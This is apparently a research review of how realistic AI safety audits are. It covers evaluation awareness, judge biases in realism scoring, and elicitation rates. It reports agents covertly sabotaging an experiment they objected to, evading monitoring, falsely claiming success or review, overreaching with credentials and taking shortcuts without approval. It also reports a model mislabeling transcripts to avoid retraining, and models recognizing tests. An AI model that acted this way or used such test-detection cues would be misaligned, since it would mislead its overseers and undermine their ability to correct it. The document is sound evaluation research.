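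One of the two quantities they report, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals the gap between the simplified lower bound and the true log probability. In one comparison, this gap was 4.3 nats for a trained sampler that took 3.7 million runs, so the bound would underestimate the probability by a factor of about 74. For a system prompt chosen with 19,000 runs, the gap was 25.2 nats, a factor of about 90 billion. A high bound is therefore strong evidence that a prompt is dangerous, but a low bound is not evidence that it is safe.

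Xun and colleagues note that the same approach could cover prompts as well as responses. If a language model simulates users, a sampler could draw whole conversations that show the behavior, in proportion to their likelihood. It would then estimate the full sum, including $D(x)$, but the estimate would apply to real users only as far as the simulation is accurate.

Researchers can measure how often common behaviors occur by counting them in real use, without the chain of premises needed to interpret an optimized input. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring appeared in about 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of misrepresenting success. These rates apply only to users and tasks like those in the sample. A behavior that occurs once in a million sessions would have less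 than a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of this size.

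## How realism is tested in red-teaming of language models

A prompt can be fluent and still describe a situation that no user would bring to a model. This is a particular problem for audits that run over many turns, because every message can read well while the conversation as a whole looks staged. In Petri, for example, an open-source tool from Anthropic, a language model called the auditor works from a short written scenario, playing the user and making up the output of any software that the target model tries to run. Another model then scores the transcript for misbehavior.

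*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an experiment on how much the wording of messages affects realism. The auditor got a tool for imitating real users' messages, based on examples from WildChat. A judge model then compared pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real chat, and picked the more realistic one. When it saw only the opening messages, it picked the audit 47% of the time, up from 23% without the tool. The tool brought no improvement when the judge saw whole conversations.

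The judge's stated reasons suggest why. With the tool, it cited unrealistic user behavior in 7% of transcripts instead of 21%, but it continued to cite harmful subject matter and overly neat stories. When it wrongly rejected a real conversation, it often cited harmful subject matter but hardly ever the story. Overly neat stories therefore seem to be a real flaw in the audits, while the objection to harmful subject matter is partly a bias of the judge.

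### What each test can miss

Cross-entropy measures how predictable the words are, so it can't detect a contrived scenario. A neatly plotted crisis written by a language model would pass most cutoffs, while a real user's message might fail because of its misspellings.

People can detect a staged scenario and explain what gave it away. For *OSynth* (2026), a collection of synthetic meeting transcripts, people who work in meeting transcription tried to tell synthetic excerpts from real ones. Those who succeeded mentioned overly explicit agendas, almost no overlapping speech and unusually clean changes of topic. But human ratings are slow, and they don't show whether the target model can recognize a test, since the model may use cues that people ignore.

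A model can judge far more transcripts than a person can, but its verdicts can be heavily biased toward one answer. For *OSynth*, GPT-5.4 judged 100 full meeting transcripts, half of them real, and called 91 real. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found the opposite error in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which confidently labeled some real coding sessions as tests. A judge's realism scores therefore mean little unless it has also scored transcripts known to be real.

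Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish real conversations from simulated ones. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) trains one for each simulator, on equal numbers of each kind of conversation, and uses its accuracy as the measure of realism. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier can't tell them apart. A high accuracy is harder to interpret, because the difference may be trivial. If every simulated customer ended each message with a period and real customers never did, a classifier could reach 100%, even if punctuation had no effect on the target model's behavior.

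All the comparisons with real conversations also depend on which model took part in the conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models rate how test-like coding conversations from real use seemed, with each conversation involving one of the same six models. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and the model in the conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. A judge that compares tests of a GPT model with real Claude conversations may therefore be partly detecting the difference between GPT and Claude.

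### Realism win rates

Kissane and colleagues prefer to show the judge an audit transcript beside a real one and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, so it would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. In one set of audits, the target model had to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

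Real materials didn't help when the scenario was implausible. In an audit where the target model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it to only 19.3%.

Menon found in *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* that judges in pairwise comparisons favored whichever transcript came second. Moving the audit transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. The effect for Sonnet is larger than the gain from real materials, so a study has to balance the order in which transcripts are shown.

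Menon also had the same judges score each transcript alone. Every audit scored below every real conversation, so the audits would win 0% of comparisons based on those scores. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, even with the order balanced, the audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet as the judge and 4% to 7% with Opus. The study used only ten audits and ten real conversations, but it shows that a win rate can make audits look more realistic than the same judge's individual scores do.

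### When the target model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would look safe in every audit. Researchers measure it by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, or by checking whether the target model mentions a test unprompted in its reasoning.

*EvalDetectBench* tests whether language models can tell test transcripts from real ones by asking them directly. It contains 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and for each judge model it selects up to five questions that best bring out this ability. The score is the probability that the judge rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from each closed-source developer did better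 than older ones. Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 for agent transcripts.

Unprompted mentions are less common but can rise quickly. *EvalDetectBench* reports, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in ordinary tests with the same model in real ChatGPT conversations.

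| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The model classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Its reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Its reasoning discusses how it is being overseen | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The model could recognize nearly every test, but its reasoning mentioned being tested in at most about a quarter of the alignment tests. Counting these mentions therefore greatly understates a model's ability to recognize tests. The model seemed to classify conversations mostly by obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

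### What a voiced suspicion shows

A model may remark in its reasoning that it is being tested without this affecting what it does next. Researchers can check for an effect by inserting or deleting such remarks and comparing what follows. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes two such studies. Schoen and colleagues found that the edits changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) adds a third, in which remarks about being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one benchmark.

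Deleting a model's remark about being tested may not remove its recognition of the test. The same paper describes a method that could separate test prompts from deployment prompts before the model had produced any reasoning. It also describes models that scored as safer after training on documents about how tests work, although their reasoning never mentioned a test. So a transcript with no stated suspicion doesn't prove that the model took the situation as real.

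Models that recognize a test don't always behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between the two in open models. Kissane and colleagues made their audits much more realistic without significantly changing how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Ivanov, who builds alignment tests, reports in a forum comment that making one of them less realistic didn't change how models behaved, but that a similar study found a change.

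The usual worry is that models behave better when they detect a test. They could also behave worse, if *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) is right to attribute some misbehavior to models giving researchers what they seem to want.

### Tests that start from ordinary tasks

Several recent studies try to avoid staged situations by starting from requests that someone might plausibly make. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. Its system, AutoElicit, proposes a plausible harm, slightly changes the instruction, and observes the agent's behavior. It then revises the instruction, using written criteria to keep the request realistic and harmless in intent. In one case, a user wanted a restricted account, and the agent enabled password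 login for the entire system.

With Claude 4.5 Haiku, up to 72.5% of the starting variations on operating-system tasks eventually led to harm. The system can revise each variation repeatedly, and each revision gives it another chance to succeed. The figure therefore measures how easily a search can find harm close to an ordinary task, not how often the agent causes harm in such tasks.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that finish a harmless task but also do something nobody authorized. In one task, agents asked to move a database to a new format copied live passwords into the resulting files. Agents overreached in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, 500 for each of 20 combinations of agent software and language model.

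This too is an elicitation rate and not a prevalence, because the method concentrates on scenarios that have already caused overreach. It divides scenarios into 120 groups and keeps a probability distribution over each group's unknown rate. If 3 of 10 runs in a group have led to overreach, the distribution is

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1+3,\; 1+7)$$

which has a mean of one third. In each round, the method draws a random rate from every group's distribution and favors the groups with the highest draws, within quotas that keep every type of overreach in the sample. Suppose two groups have true rates of 5% and 40%. Splitting the runs equally gives an overall rate of 22.5%, but giving the second group 90% of the runs gives 36.5%, although the agent is the same.

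Rates ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across agents, and the agent software accounted for 56% of the variation, compared with 21% for the language model. Running the right model in the wrong software may therefore affect a test's realism more than its wording does. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, found that properties of the instructions given to testers, such as length, predicted how often simulated attacks succeeded.

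Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, wrote seven workplace tasks rather than searching for failures. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud computing budget is running out, and the agent can request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Each task has a baseline version and seven others, most of which change a single condition, such as whether anyone is watching. Each of ten models did every version three times.

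The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline (33 more of that version's 210 runs). Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. The two versions differ only in the blocked procedure, so the block caused the increase, which would be hard to establish by searching for failures. The 5.1% average is less meaningful because it depends on how many of the eight versions make the shortcut tempting.

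### The summer 2026 scenarios and their critics

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, started by imagining serious failures. They then wrote simulated workplaces in which those failures could happen and revised the scenarios until some models misbehaved. In one scenario, an AI agent works on a fictional research project to which it has objected on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in one run. Ten other models never interfered covertly in a total of 200 runs, though many interfered openly.

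Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the rate. A result of 11 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 74%, and even 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn that they revised this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for a version of the scenario that would affect it. They present the results as warning signs, not as a ranking or forecast.

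Critics object to this kind of scenario. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that roleplay can make it unclear whether a model is showing its own tendencies or playing a character. Jones and colleagues argue that work on agentic misalignment overlooks more immediate harms, which come from agents misunderstanding what users want. The strongest evidence for the critics comes from Gram, a set of audits of Gemini agents. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that measured sabotage in Gram fell to nearly zero when the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave.

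In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is far too small to show that suspicion caused the sabotage, and the four cases without voiced suspicion don't prove that the model believed the scenario was real. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from transcripts with no voiced suspicion, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out subtler awareness.

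Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss as contrived. They gave models transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, and asked whether it had complied. The right label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train such behavior out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt said this about the opposite label, the rate was 16.7%. The two prompts are equally artificial, so artificiality alone can't explain the difference. A real labeling prompt might not mention how the labels would be used, and when the prompt left this out, the rate was 27.8%.

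Lynch and colleagues also cite a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code contribution. Milder misconduct is easier to find in ordinary use. In real coding sessions that Transluce examined, agents merged code without authorization and falsely claimed that it had passed review. These cases make the general concern about agents more credible, but they don't show how often the scenarios from summer 2026 would occur.

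### Replaying real conversations

A more direct way to make a test realistic is to take its conversations from real use. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted misbehavior in these replies to forecast how often it would occur after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, from which OpenAI had removed identifying information.

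On all three measures of evaluation awareness in the table, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. The forecast rates correlated closely with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Among types of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. That comparison covers only disallowed content, for which both methods made predictions.

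But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked.

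Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use public ones as a partial substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT data. Both kinds of forecast, like any count from ordinary conversations, are likely to miss very rare failures.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real public coding sessions partway through and let an auditor continue them toward a chosen situation, such as one involving a file that the agent has no permission to change. These audits had a realism win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits built from scratch, all measured against the same comparison set. The target model raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 5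 of 900 audits. The unaltered beginning may explain part of this success, because a judge that reads the whole transcript sees less invented text.

The targeted behavior occurred in 1% to 94% of the audits, depending heavily on the situation the auditor introduced. This rate therefore doesn't measure how prevalent the behavior is, even when an audit begins realistically.

### Filtering and optimizing for realism

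Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter that works as a hard constraint. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before the target model sees it and rejects any that seems implausible, which must then be rewritten. This resembles projection, except that the new message need not be the nearest acceptable one. A soft penalty would allow a somewhat artificial message if it revealed enough about the model. SNARE also sets a hard limit of two nudges per scenario, because three or more would make the pressure obvious.

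The filter and rewritten scenarios together reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The filter can't remove every cue, because some are essential to the scenario. For example, a test of how a model uses secret information has to give it secret information. Several models also took fewer unrequested actions after the changes, apparently because the opportunities for misbehavior had become so subtle that the models missed them. A lower rate of misbehavior after filtering may therefore mean that the test no longer measures how models respond to those opportunities.

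Ahlqvist and colleagues go further and maximize realism. For each turn, the auditor writes four candidate messages. A copy of the target model criticizes each one, the auditor revises it, and another copy picks the version that looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four results compete in a knockout. The table shows the realism win rate, with each target model also acting as the judge.

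| Target model | Ordinary audit | Optimized audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Some of this gain may come from errors in the judge's verdict. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a message's true realism and a random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of four messages will score 1.46 above the mean but be only 0.73 more realistic, with the other half of the gain coming from error. A consistent bias is worse, because selection favors the same error at every turn of the audit. Here the same model selects the messages and then judges the finished audit, so any blind spot affects both steps.

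According to two other judge models, the target models' reasoning also mentioned tests less often in the optimized audits. This suggests that the improvement isn't only judge error. But no one checked the realism verdicts against human judgments. The method also lets a model help design its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of collusion but did not investigate it.

Optimizing for realism also changed what the audits tested. In audits of GPT-5.5, the score for following the assigned scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Requests became less blunt, and situations that had provoked drastic action disappeared. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less as a result, while Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. When the researchers spent a similar amount of computation on longer audits with many branches, the worst branches contained more misbehavior but were less realistic.

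One remedy is to improve the judge along with the tests. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate the output of software, and alternated between improving the simulator and improving a judge that tried to detect it. After eight rounds, the simulated runs passed as real 49.5% of the time when the simulator had access to the original session and code, compared with 11.6% when it did not. Another judge might notice something this one missed, so Williams and colleagues also compared behavior. They reran real sessions with the same model that had originally handled them, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the originals.
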